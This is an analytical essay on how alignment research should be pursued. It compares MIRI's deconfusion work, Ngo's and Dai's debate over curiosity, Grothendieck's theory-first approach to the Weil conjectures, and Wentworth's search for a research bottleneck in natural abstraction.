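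The dialogue explains what MIRI thought it was doing, but it is weak evidence that MIRI was right. Readers side with Beth because they know orbital mechanics exists, but they don't know whether there is an equally useful theory of minds to be found. One reader complained that the dialogue never explains why the problem needs solving in advance, since ordinary rocket engineers can launch, miss and try again. Answering that complaint requires Yudkowsky's separate argument that developers get only one critical try. Another reader pointed out that Beth at least knows where the Moon is. Even a theory that predicted how a mind would develop would not tell anyone which goals to give it.

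A later post on LessWrong raised a subtler problem with the comparison. Physicists could find the laws of motion only by watching things move, so in Beth's world more data about cannonballs would never hurt. The comparison therefore gives no reason to do theory *instead of* studying current AI systems. The post offers an admittedly silly alternative, set in 1666, in which a man called Isaac fears something he calls "fluxions" but can describe it only by pointing to cooling coffee and swinging pendulums. He refuses to specialise in coffee because it may be a small and unusual part of the subject. His vague idea may lead to differential equations or to nothing. How a theorist should spend her time depends heavily on whether today's neural networks are like the coffee or like the cannonballs.

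### Deconfusion

Beth's kind of work is deconfusion, or learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", as Nate Soares (2018) puts it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. For example, when he was ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happened if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out better concepts, which is why Soares was no longer confused by the time he was twenty. Under these concepts, two collections are the same size when their members can be paired off, so adding eight members to an endless list leaves its size unchanged, and subtraction can't be assumed to work on infinite sizes as it does on ordinary numbers.

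Soares also points to electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed those intuitions in a few equations that other people could use and build on. Soares thinks that MIRI's work was at the Faraday stage and would be of little use to others until somebody distilled it. He chose this example from among successes, and Faraday is an odd model for a theory-first programme because his intuitions came from years of experiments.

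One confusion Soares wants to clear up is what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Deep Blue, a chess program, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, reason only about a board, which seems to be one reason nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world. Some alignment difficulties apparently begin only when a system reasons about the real world, so a safety engineer would very much like to know when that happens. But Soares can't say what the distinction is. An ancient hunter-gatherer who believed the forest was full of spirits was reasoning about the real world, despite being badly wrong about it, while a chess program with a perfect picture of its board is not. Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he suspects that even his way of asking this question is confused.

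He also expects the work to be serial, meaning people can't resolve some confusions until they have resolved others. If he is right, a field that starts late can't catch up just by hiring more people. This gives him a reason to begin early even though he can't say what the work will lead to.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant identified one place where the existing concepts fail, which is the standard model of a rational agent. In that model, the agent stands outside its environment, can represent it in every detail, and never has to think about its own parts. A chess program fits the model fairly well, but a household robot does not, because it is one of the objects in the house. The robot is far too small to represent its surroundings in every detail, it can damage or modify itself, and its parts may work against each other.

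*Embedded Curiosities* (2018), MIRI's conclusion to the series, expresses the worry that developers will build powerful systems while using wrong basic concepts of agency. AI companies are unlikely to correct those concepts by default, because they can improve their systems by trial and error, much as evolution produced human brains without any understanding of agency. MIRI warns against linking each puzzle directly to a way AI might fail. It doesn't expect a future system to cause trouble by being "too Bayesian", for example.

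That last point also counts against the case. If evolution and AI companies can produce intelligence without understanding it, perhaps developers can also align it without understanding it. Soares answers that people need to aim more powerful systems more precisely, and he again cites birth control as a sign that evolution aimed badly. Demski and Garrabrant set aside the question of which insights AI really needs, saying that the arguments over it are long. They make a good case that people are confused about agency, but they don't show that alignment has to wait until the confusion is gone.

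MIRI saw all of this as work on the core problems, not a detour from them. Soares describes his colleagues as taking a "straight shot" at those problems, and he later became one of the best-known critics of research that avoids them. Someone who thinks the confusion is the central problem can count deconfusion as a direct attack on it. The disagreement is over whether anyone should try to design a solution before the confusion clears.

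### Ngo's argument against theories of change

Demski and Garrabrant valued curiosity partly because it encourages researchers to recheck their assumptions, while a researcher intent on practical impact may rely on shaky premises to reach an answer sooner. But they said curiosity was not their ultimate reason for choosing these problems. Ngo defends curiosity more strongly. In December 2025 Nanda's team published the case for its turn to pragmatic interpretability, and Ngo commented that he was sceptical of several of its considerations, including theories of change, comparative advantage, having the most impact and work that is useful within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths.

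Ngo then offered what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, or Darwin how evolution would, and they would have done even worse if they had tried before inventing their theories. Finally, Ngo asked the reader to imagine that Newton and Darwin had considered only plans they expected to work within a decade, with the tension that such a deadline brings.

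The rest of Ngo's comment was about the field more than Nanda's team, as he clarified after Shah objected that some people simply believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. Ngo thinks a generation of safety researchers has become "marginalist", and that large parts of the field do not even aspire to work that could solve misalignment. He called pragmatic interpretability another step in that direction, though a more principled one than his other examples. It looks to him as if everyone has given up, including many older researchers. But he says MIRI, Christiano and a few others once aimed to understand intelligence at a fundamental level, so they at least know what they gave up on. He wants newcomers to know that they can still pursue this aim. He suspects effective altruism pushed his generation toward arguments about impact, though he expects the full story is more complicated.

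The reviewer who gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of +4 holds a similar view. The reviewer thinks people can do great alignment work without trying to solve the problem directly, by following their curiosity and research taste, "if those are well-developed enough". The reviewer would rather see alignment as a field that aims at deep scientific understanding than one that aims to solve a given big problem. The condition is important, but nobody in this exchange explains how a young researcher or a funder could tell whether the researcher's curiosity and taste are developed enough.

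The examples of Newton and Darwin show that work can matter enormously even if its author has no theory of change, but they aren't evidence that researchers do better without one, because we remember the curious people who succeeded and have forgotten most of those who failed. To support Ngo's conclusion, we would also need to know how often planning for impact leads people to miss something important.

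In 2026 Ngo supplied some evidence of that kind, though it concerns a different harm. In *What just happened?* he argues that researchers can easily fool themselves when reasoning about impact, because there are so many possible futures that they can always find one in which their favourite project helps. His example is OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web. When he joined the company in 2021, a colleague told him it could count as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it. Ngo describes it as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. In his view, having a theory of change did nothing to keep the project from speeding up the technology its researchers worried about.

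Ngo was there, but he tells the story in support of his own view, and others dispute parts of it. Christiano has argued that the training method OpenAI's alignment researchers developed was not very important to ChatGPT's effect. A commenter on the first part of Ngo's retrospective suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, researchers with better habits of thought might have had the same results.

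Ngo does have a rough theory of change for understanding intelligence. He says that MIRI and Christiano both seemed to value this understanding mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. He hopes that people could instead use it to align a neural network that somebody else has built without that understanding, which is why he is now excited about agent foundations. So he apparently objects less to having a theory of change than to choosing projects by it, or to demanding one before the science exists.

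This hope depends on there being a theory simple enough to find. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* summarizes Ngo's view that science progresses through new concepts that together form a new way of describing the world, and that the old way mostly hinders this. A commenter told him that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that looks messy only because nobody understands it. This is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of minds, but it gives little reason to expect one, and Ngo conceded that not every field has found such a theory.

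### From ancient Greece to the Moon

Benson-Tilsen thinks mathematical foundations would probably help in the end, but he is doubtful about when. He made the earlier comparison with ancient Greek technology when a commenter asked what proper alignment research would look like if current work did not qualify. He replied that most state-of-the-art alignment work is like drawing nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye, and that some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone. He said grinding stone might eventually lead to telescopes, which would show the Moon more clearly without bringing anyone closer to it, and much later to camera lenses, which would be of some use on the trip.

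He thinks slightly better of experiments in which researchers add or subtract a pattern of activity inside a network to see how its behaviour changes. He mentions "cheese vectors", which came from a network trained to find cheese in a maze. He compares these experiments to mixing substances at random, which won't work but might lead someone to an explosive, and explosives eventually lead to rocket fuel.

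In the same comparison, most agent foundations work is like mathematicians amusing themselves. He considers this healthy and wants the field to have some of it. Over the long term it builds up to calculus, which is needed to plan a Moon flight, but it takes a really long time. Soares uses Archimedes, who solved problems that belong to calculus, to show that a person can work usefully with an idea long before anyone formalises it. The example supports the case for theory, but it also suggests that a field can wait a very long time for it, since Archimedes died in 212 BC, nearly nineteen centuries before Newton.

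Benson-Tilsen believes that an approach nobody has found yet, neither agent foundations nor work on current systems, might solve alignment within about fifty years. He admits that his preference for it over agent foundations is basically a guess about method, and he isn't sure that agent foundations researchers would disagree with him about their prospects. He also warns that anyone who will talk only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" is searching under the streetlight, which means choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on. Mathematicians can do this just as experimenters can.

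### Knowing when to stop

A researcher who follows her curiosity can spend a career on side questions, and alignment gives her few signs that she has. Scientists normally check a theory against observations, and mathematicians check a theorem against its axioms. *Agent foundations*, an essay subtitled "not really math, not really science", starts from this contrast. A theorem about ideal agents may be correct and still not describe anything that anyone will build.

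Soares concedes much of this. He says outsiders have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and that successful deconfusion tends to sound obvious once somebody has stated it. Even Beth, a character his colleague invented, can only choose the next tractable question that confuses her and hope to be less confused afterwards.

MIRI did have a partial safeguard. As Ngo recalls, Soares said in 2015 that its research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. This test rules out many idle puzzles, because anyone able to solve the real problem could also answer any question that passes it. It doesn't rule out questions that an expert could answer easily but would never need to, and Beth admits that her cannonball may be one of these. Other mathematicians have accepted similar risks.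 Grothendieck compared building general theory until a problem becomes easy to a rising sea, and this approach also depends on faith that the theory will turn out to apply to the problem.

### Curiosity helped to create the problem

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, raised a more basic worry in reply to Ngo's December comment. He agreed that curiosity drives important discoveries and said it had driven most of his own work. But he asked whether curiosity had also been the main driver of AI progress, at least until money and power became the main motives in recent years. If so, telling alignment researchers to follow their curiosity encourages the same motive that made alignment urgent.

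Dai would hesitate to give that advice even to people already working on safety. If researchers solve only the problems that developers can easily see, developers may release a system sooner while the less visible problems remain, and the research will have done harm. He thinks his own curiosity has mostly led him to useful things, through luck or some skill he doesn't understand. But even his interest in cryptocurrency may have done more harm than good.

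Ngo replied that AI researchers in the first few decades were trying to understand thought. He thought the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks that now dominates AI, paused that effort because researchers turned to improving scores that were easy to measure. On this account, the trouble came from people losing their curiosity about minds. He admitted that such stories are easy to fit to the past. To make his own more testable, he predicted, without having checked, that researchers had once avoided deep learning because critics said it explained nothing about cognition.

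The division is less clear-cut than Ngo suggests. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* also holds that modern AI engineering is about building and training enormous networks, "not about comprehending minds". A commenter there found it strange to think that AI became less scientific just as it gained machine intelligence to study, since earlier theories had succeeded or failed mostly because of their advocates' status. Even if Ngo's prediction is correct, many people could have gone into deep learning out of curiosity about what the networks would do.

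Dai and Ngo also disagreed about strategy. Dai thinks that people need to reason carefully about consequences, because the world changes too quickly for intuitions and fixed rules to keep working. Ngo asked where such reasoning had gone well. Dai struggled to think of good examples, because humans are very bad at it, he said. He thought virtues probably worked better when the world changed more slowly and people could learn from their mistakes, but he did not see how virtues could lead people to good strategies on the first try in a fast-changing world. Ngo replied that if people are so bad at reasoning about consequences, they should prefer strategies that don't require much of it, and that scientific skill and good character might be enough.

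Ngo's reply weakens the alternative Dai proposes, but Dai's objection still stands. If people forecast badly, a researcher should distrust both her detailed story about how a project will help and her feeling that an interesting question is harmless.

### Understanding that makes AI more capable

Developers who learned what optimisation or agency really is might use the knowledge to build stronger systems before anyone uses it to align them. Soares considered this risk in 2018 with two comparisons. The first was interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of error. For the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives a lower and an upper limit, about 1.97 and 2.03, and guarantees that the answer lies between them. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so its inventor could publish it without worry. The second was probability theory, which was central to how people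 discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability.

Soares could not tell which of these an understanding of alignment would resemble, and he thought the consequences of an insight might not appear for five or ten years. He considered the danger smaller if AGI was close, because developers would have little time to turn a new theory into better systems. But a deep theory would also have less time to help with alignment.

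MIRI responded by keeping most new results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. Researchers reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. The policy also made it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. Losing outside criticism is a serious problem for research whose progress is already so hard to judge. Secrecy also only postpones the decision about whether to share the theory, because it can't help unless the people who build AI eventually learn it.

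Ngo defends his position mostly by comparing it with the alternative. He thinks practical alignment work at the AI companies has already advanced capabilities a great deal. But a former MIRI researcher, commenting on his retrospective, pointed out that Ngo also credits new concepts with driving science forward, so successful work on agent foundations should advance capabilities too. Ngo agreed that this was an important point and a deep gap in his case. He said he had some intuitions for why conceptual work favours alignment over capabilities much more than other alignment research does, but still needed to find a way to bridge the gap.

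He also argued that MIRI's plan would do little harm if it failed, because it began with theory instead of large amounts of money and computing power. That seems fair so far, since Soares noted in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories and were not supposed to. But a theory that developers ignore is safe only because it doesn't affect what they build, and Ngo's hope for agent foundations depends on the theory eventually doing so.

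## Grothendieck's rising sea and how it fared in mathematics

Alexander Grothendieck's work is a better test of building knowledge first than Newton's or Darwin's. In 1958 he announced a programme to rebuild algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and he pursued it for twelve years at a research institute outside Paris. He intended the programme to lead to solutions to a set of famous problems, so we can see which ones his general theory solved.

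### The nut and the sea

Grothendieck described his method in the 1980s in his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*. He compared a problem to a nut. Some mathematicians set a chisel against the shell and hammer until it cracks. He preferred to leave the nut in water, rub it from time to time and wait for weeks or months, until "hand pressure is enough", in the translation on nLab, a mathematical wiki. He later compared the unknown to a stretch of hard ground by the shore. The sea comes in so quietly that nothing seems to happen, but it eventually surrounds the ground that resisted it.

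The water stands for general theory, and the hope is that a problem will become simple once somebody states it generally enough. The philosopher of mathematics Colin McLarty subtitled his 2003 essay on the image "Grothendieck on simplicity and generality". Steven Landsburg explains the idea in *the generalist* (The Big Questions, 2014) with a clockmaker who drops a clock and studies its gears and springs to find out why it fell, when he would do better to ask what else falls.

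Grothendieck also said that one should never try to prove anything that is not almost obvious. The mathematician Arthur Ogus, quoted in Jackson's biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant* (2004), explains that if a result does not yet look almost obvious, the mathematician isn't ready to work on it and should prepare the way. Ogus did not take the advice as a call for modest aims. Soares expresses much the same idea when he remarks that successful deconfusion tends to sound obvious afterwards.

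### What Weil conjectured

In 1949 the mathematician André Weil published several linked conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. One such system has only the numbers 0 to 4. After each calculation we keep the remainder on division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. Division also works because 5 is prime, so mathematicians call the system the field of five elements.

We can find every solution of *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 in the field with five elements by hand, because the only squares in that field are 0, 1 and 4.

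| *x* | *x*³ + *x* + 1 | *y* | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 or 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 11, which leaves 1 | 1 or 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 31, which leaves 1 | 1 or 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 69, which leaves 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

That makes 8 solutions, and geometers add one "point at infinity" to complete the curve, for a total of 9. If the values in the second column were random, we would expect about 5 solutions, and so about 6 points. The conjectures imply that the true count for a curve of this kind differs from 6 by at most 2√5, or about 4.5, and here it differs by 3.

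They also predict the counts in larger systems. The field of five elements sits inside fields of 25, 125 and 625 elements, and so on. For this curve, the count in the field of five elements determines two numbers, α and β, which give the count in all the larger ones. They satisfy α + β = −3 and αβ = 5, and in the field with 5ⁿ elements the curve has 5ⁿ + 1 − (αⁿ + βⁿ) points. With *n* = 1 this gives 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, as it should. With *n* = 2, α² + β² = (−3)² − 2 × 5 = −1, so there are 27 points. With *n* = 3 there are 108.

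Solving for α and β gives (−3 ± √−11)/2. Both have absolute value √5, so their sum is at most 2√5 in absolute value, which gives the bound. There are two numbers because the complex solutions of such an equation form a doughnut-shaped surface, which has two independent loops.

Weil conjectured that something similar holds for smooth shapes of every dimension. A finite list of numbers should determine all the counts, and the holes in the corresponding complex shape should determine the length of the list. The numbers should also come in pairs, as α and β do. The hardest conjecture is that, in a field of *q* elements, a number that belongs to an *i*-dimensional hole has absolute value *q* to the power *i*/2. Mathematicians call this conjecture a Riemann hypothesis because it resembles Riemann's statement about the prime numbers.

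Weil had reasons to believe all this. Schneps recounts in *The Grothendieck-Serre Correspondence* that Weil had proved the conjectures for curves and for abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the curve above.

### What the new theory delivered

Weil also saw how a general proof might go. Suppose we raise each coordinate of a solution to the fifth power. If the coordinates all lie in the field of five elements, the solution is unchanged. For example, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. If any coordinate lies only in a larger field, the solution changes. So the solutions we want to count are exactly the points that this operation leaves unchanged.

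Topologists could already count such fixed points for ordinary shapes. They used cohomology, which attaches algebraic objects to a shape to record its holes, and looked at what the operation does to those objects. Nobody had a cohomology theory that worked over finite fields, but Weil listed the properties it would need, and his conjectures would follow from them.

Jean-Pierre Serre, Grothendieck's friend and correspondent, tried two ways of building a cohomology theory that could prove the Weil conjectures, and both failed. Grothendieck replaced the old notion of geometric space with a much more general one, the scheme, and used it to develop étale and ℓ-adic cohomology with Michael Artin and others. The seminar notes eventually filled almost 10,000 pages. By his own account, he could prove two of the four conjectures by April 1963, and Schneps thinks he had probably proved a third one by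 the end of 1966.

So the general theory solved problems that Grothendieck had not designed to suit it. But he also had a specific goal. Schneps notes that he opened a 1958 lecture by explaining that the goal that first inspired schemes was to find the cohomology theory Weil had asked for. He had an aim, a list of requirements and a known argument from those requirements to the answer. That looks much like the theory of change that Ngo thinks great discoveries do without. However, the mathematician Bob Thomason told Landsburg that Grothendieck succeeded because he was trying to understand geometry while everyone else was trying to prove a theorem. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can choose a direction with a specific problem in mind and then build far more theory than the problem requires.

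A direct attack also succeeded during these years. In November 1959 Bernard Dwork phoned a colleague to say that he had proved the first conjecture, that a finite list of numbers determines the counts. He used *p*-adic analysis, a kind of calculus built around a prime number, instead of the cohomology theory that most experts thought necessary. Schneps finds that Dwork's proof had little or no effect on Grothendieck's plans. Grothendieck's own proof came more than three years later, but it was more general and came with a theory that also settled other conjectures.

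### Deligne's route to the last conjecture

To prove the conjecture about sizes, Grothendieck planned to go further in the same direction. In August 1965 he wrote to Serre setting out what he later called the standard conjectures, which Enrico Bombieri had formulated independently. They concern algebraic cycles, which are built from smaller shapes, also defined by polynomial equations, inside a given shape, such as curves on a surface. Roughly, Grothendieck conjectured that certain constructions in cohomology always come from such cycles, and that certain numbers counting the intersections of cycles have a definite sign. Serre had used similar facts about signs to prove an analogue of Weil's last conjecture for shapes over the complex numbers. The standard conjectures, if true, would imply all of Weil's.

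Proving them required a way of producing enough cycles. Grothendieck ended the letter by asking whether Serre would like to think about it, and said he was writing "because I have no ideas".

Pierre Deligne, who had studied with Grothendieck, proved the last conjecture another way. He lectured on the proof in Cambridge in the summer of 1973 and published it in 1974. He relied on ℓ-adic cohomology throughout, but a key idea came from a paper by R. A. Rankin on modular forms, a classical subject far from Grothendieck's interests. John Tate told Jackson that the proof needed a more classical ingredient, and that this was "Grothendieck's blind spot".

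One step of the proof shows how Deligne combined the old and new mathematics. Suppose α is a number on Weil's list. Deligne first used Rankin's idea to prove that the size of α is within a factor of √*q* of the predicted value. Then he multiplied *k* copies of the shape together into one much larger shape. The new cohomology shows that αᵏ is on the list for this larger shape, and the same rough bound applies there too, still with a factor of √*q*. Taking *k*th roots shows that the size of α is within a factor of *q* to the power 1/(2*k*) of the predicted value. When *q* is 5, a single copy allows an error factor of 2.24, but a hundred copies allow only 1.008. Since *k* can be as large as we like, α must have exactly the predicted size.

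### How mathematicians judged the result

William Messing and Nicholas Katz explained Deligne's proof to Grothendieck over dinner that July. Messing remembered him as "pretty excited" but disappointed that the proof left the standard conjectures undecided. Deligne found Grothendieck less interested than he would have been in a proof that developed the theory of motives, his projected common source for all the cohomology theories. "Since the proof used a trick, he did not care," Deligne told Jackson. Schneps writes that Grothendieck later bitterly criticized the method. Katz thought Grothendieck had always cared about the Weil conjectures mainly as the visible part of some deeper structure.

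Serre liked any proof of a good theorem, whatever its style. In a 1986 letter, he granted that the "rising tide" had worked in algebraic geometry but doubted that it worked as well in number theory. He asked whether Grothendieck had left mathematics because he realised, around 1968 to 1970, that the method was powerless against questions of that type. Galchen (2022), in *The Grothendieck Mystery*, gives the last Weil conjecture as an example of what Serre meant, but in the longer extract that Schneps prints, Serre refers only to number theory in general. In his reply, Grothendieck referred Serre to a passage about the spiritual stagnation he had felt during his years of doing only mathematics. Schneps finds it impossible to believe that Grothendieck thought his methods had reached a dead end.

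Landsburg says Deligne solved the problem largely by immersing it in Grothendieck's sea and then, at the last minute, bringing out a chisel. That seems the fairest verdict. Deligne needed the cohomology theory to move between a shape and its many copies, but he might never have proved the last conjecture if he had waited until it looked almost obvious.

Grothendieck valued motives most, but that part of the theory stalled. Among his twelve "big ideas", he considered schemes and étale cohomology the most powerful tools but counted motives among the deepest, according to extracts from his memoir in Panza (2022), *Grothendieck’s Promenade, or the Eulogy of Solitude*. Deligne told Jackson that motives required a supply of algebraic cycles that Grothendieck "tried very hard" to construct and could not. A researcher who judged the programme by depth would have put more effort into motives, even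 though the tools that solved Weil's problems were already available.

Grothendieck's success is also weak evidence about how well the method works for other people. Katz thought that less gifted mathematicians who take the same approach usually end up with "sterile generalities", and that Grothendieck "somehow knew what general things to think about". Landsburg allows that Grothendieck may have been partly lucky in his choice of problems. As with Newton and Darwin, nobody has counted the people who took a similar approach and failed.

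### The standard conjectures today

More than sixty years after the letter to Serre, nobody has proved the standard conjectures in general. For shapes over the complex numbers, the conjecture about signs follows from older results in Hodge theory, as *Standard conjecture of Hodge type for powers of abelian varieties* (2025) explains. The main remaining one is the Lefschetz standard conjecture, which would imply all the others over the complex numbers, according to *The Lefschetz standard conjectures for 4d-dimensional Kummer-type hyper-Kaehler varieties* (2025). Mathematicians have known since 1968 that it holds for abelian varieties, and they continue to prove it for other special families. But *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) still lists it as unproved in general, even over the complex numbers.

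Finite fields, the setting of Weil's problems, are harder. One of the standard conjectures is that two cycles have the same class in cohomology exactly when they intersect every other cycle of the right dimension in the same way. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026) proves this for abelian varieties of dimension at most four and all their powers.

A larger advance may have come from an unreleased OpenAI model, which wrote 722 mathematical manuscripts that the company released in October 2026. One claims to prove the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with a particularly rich set of symmetries. The Hodge conjecture predicts which features of a shape's cohomology come from algebraic cycles. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) points out that this proof, together with earlier results by James Milne, would prove the conjecture about signs for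 all abelian varieties, including those over finite fields. That survey marks the proof "not formalized", meaning that no computer has checked it line by line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that three of the manuscripts have been withdrawn, all of them without computer-checked proofs. Some specialists already rely on the result, and *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026) describes it as proved.

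Even if the proof holds up, it covers only abelian varieties, for which Weil had proved his conjectures before Grothendieck began. A mathematician who insisted on proving the last Weil conjecture through the standard conjectures would still not have a proof for all varieties.

### Famous problems and the people who solve them

The mathematician Terence Tao has long advised students not to become obsessed too early with a single big problem or theory. They may spend years on it before anyone has the tools for it, and neglect smaller problems that would have taught them something. The warning applies to both sides of the alignment dispute, since someone can fixate on a grand theory of agency as easily as on the diamond-maker.

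In Metz (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, Tao calls famous problems "lighthouses" that attract the efforts of scientists. He thinks much of their value lies in what people learn while trying to solve them, and compares a machine that supplies the answer to one that lifts the weights for you at the gym. The Weil conjectures did attract and guide such efforts, including Serre's failed attempts, Dwork's analysis and Grothendieck's schemes. Mathematicians kept using the resulting theory after the conjectures were settled.

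In a 2000 essay on the "two cultures" of mathematics, Timothy Gowers contrasted people who build theories to understand mathematics with people who mainly want to solve problems. He counted himself among the problem solvers and defended their work against the charge that it lacks depth. In combinatorics, his own field, people usually carry general principles from one problem to the next rather than a large body of theory. If he is right, the best way to work depends on the subject, and we can't infer from Grothendieck's success in geometry which kind of subject alignment is. The last Weil conjecture needed someone who belonged to both cultures. Deligne, who proved it, had learned the new theory from Grothendieck and also knew Rankin's paper, which Grothendieck didn't know about.

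### What carries over to alignment

The clearest link between the rising sea and alignment is biographical. Daniel Murfet, who now works on singular learning theory, trained as an algebraic geometer. Before he turned to alignment, he gave the name The Rising Sea to a website of his notes on geometry in Grothendieck's style. Ravi Vakil used the same name for a textbook on the subject, according to nLab. Murfet has said that the two books that influenced him most as a mathematician are Grothendieck's treatise on geometry and Sumio Watanabe's book on singular learning theory. These facts describe Murfet's background but don't show that the method will work on minds.

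Such an argument would have to address three advantages that Grothendieck had. The first was an exactly stated problem. In 1949, mathematicians could agree on what Weil's conjectures meant even if they disagreed about whether they were true, and anyone could test them on an example as small as the one above. Weil had also described the missing theory well enough that people could recognise it once they had it. Alignment's central problems have almost nothing like this. Researchers on asymptotic guarantees can state some narrower questions exactly, but nobody can write down the general theorem that a theory of minds should prove.

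In November 2026, a committee of five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to give a central theory in physics a rigorous basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof runs to about a million lines of computer-checked code, with a version in ordinary language that the committee members "do not claim to fully understand". They could accept the proof because they had checked that the code addressed the right problem. Ten days later, an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis, produced with the AI model Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that the 17 million lines of code have passed several independent checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable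 version ran past 250,000 pages.

Grothendieck would presumably have cared even less for such proofs than for Deligne's. But a correct proof that nobody understands might be enough for an engineer who needs to know whether a system is safe. Somebody would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check, without leaving out anything important. The need for that definition is a reason to value deconfusion, even for people with no taste for deep theory.

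Grothendieck's second advantage was that mathematicians could check an answer. Katz and Messing could explain the main new ideas in Deligne's proof in an evening, and experts could settle whether it was correct by reading the details. Alignment researchers have part of this advantage. They can check a theorem about ideal agents or test a claim about an existing model, but neither result need hold for a future system. Dwork and Deligne could try a trick without worrying that it might only seem to work. An alignment researcher who finds a clever way around a theoretical obstacle has more reason to worry, which strengthens the case for understanding why a method works.

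Finally, mathematicians had no deadline. They took about 25 years to settle Weil's conjectures, and the wait harmed no one. Grothendieck could spend years on foundations before anyone knew whether they would support a proof, and the standard conjectures can still be left open without harm. Alignment researchers may have a deadline, though they disagree about when it falls. If it falls within a decade or two, a theory that develops at the pace of Grothendieck's would have to be well under way already, and someone would still have to find the equivalent of Deligne's last step.

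## The middle position: related knowledge tested against a fixed goal

Grothendieck could check a new cohomology theory against the list of properties Weil had asked for. Alignment researchers who build related knowledge have no such list, so they need another way to notice when their work is no longer relevant. Those in the middle position choose a subject broader than any one central problem, because they expect many solutions to depend on it, and they regularly check that what they have learned still bears on the goal.

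John Wentworth and Google DeepMind's interpretability team both work this way, though at very different speeds. Wentworth has spent years on the mathematics of concepts, which he tests on gases, toy simulations and image generators. The DeepMind team likes to know within two weeks whether a project is making progress, and mostly tests its ideas on current language models.

### Wentworth's search for a bottleneck

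In the first version of *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed to sort out the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns and pursues human values, before AGI kills everyone. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although he expected AGI in perhaps 10 to 15 years.

He agreed that researchers could invent proxy measures of alignment and improve their scores, but he compared this to extending the range of gliders to reach the Moon. Someone who wanted to get from medieval castles to skyscrapers would do better to study metals and loaded beams than to build ever taller stone towers. They would still run many experiments, mostly on beams.

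Wentworth expected to move faster than MIRI because he thought it had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, when it should have asked what agents in general are like. For example, MIRI studied its tiling problem using systems that prove theorems about their successors. Wentworth would start from something like a bacterium that copies itself imperfectly, because he could then compare the theory with how real organisms evolve.

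In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth describes how he chooses what to study. He imagines many routes to aligned AI and looks for a subproblem that blocks most of them, which he calls a robust bottleneck. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not know which design would work, but almost any design would require quick prototypes and a way to see the electric fields inside the material. His candidate for alignment is natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts if they learn from the same environment.

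The approach Wentworth describes most often is to look through an AI system's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, then direct the system's problem-solving toward it. To do this, engineers must know which structures inside the network are concepts. Researchers have tried single neurons and various combinations of them, and usually find that each responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they picked units that were easy to measure, and he writes that "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He runs into the same issue with the tiling problem, since a theory of things that copy themselves has to say what counts as a copy.

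Wentworth considers abstraction a bottleneck because he can trace several routes back to it, but he rejects the routes that avoid it. He gives roughly a 10% chance that developers can end up with an aligned system simply by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. Someone who gave that route a 60% chance would conclude that abstraction is useful but not a bottleneck. So Wentworth's choice of subject depends on his pessimism about ordinary methods, just as Soares's test of research plans depends on the sharp left turn.

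### A definition that holds under pressure

Wentworth wants definitions that keep working when a clever adversary, or a powerful AI system, searches for ways around them. His example is a secure device that leaks a faint radio signal. Its engineers make sure the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the signals inside the device, but an adversary still extracts information using subtler statistics. If the engineers had instead made sure the leaked signal had no mutual information with the internal signals, nobody could have learned anything about them from the leak.

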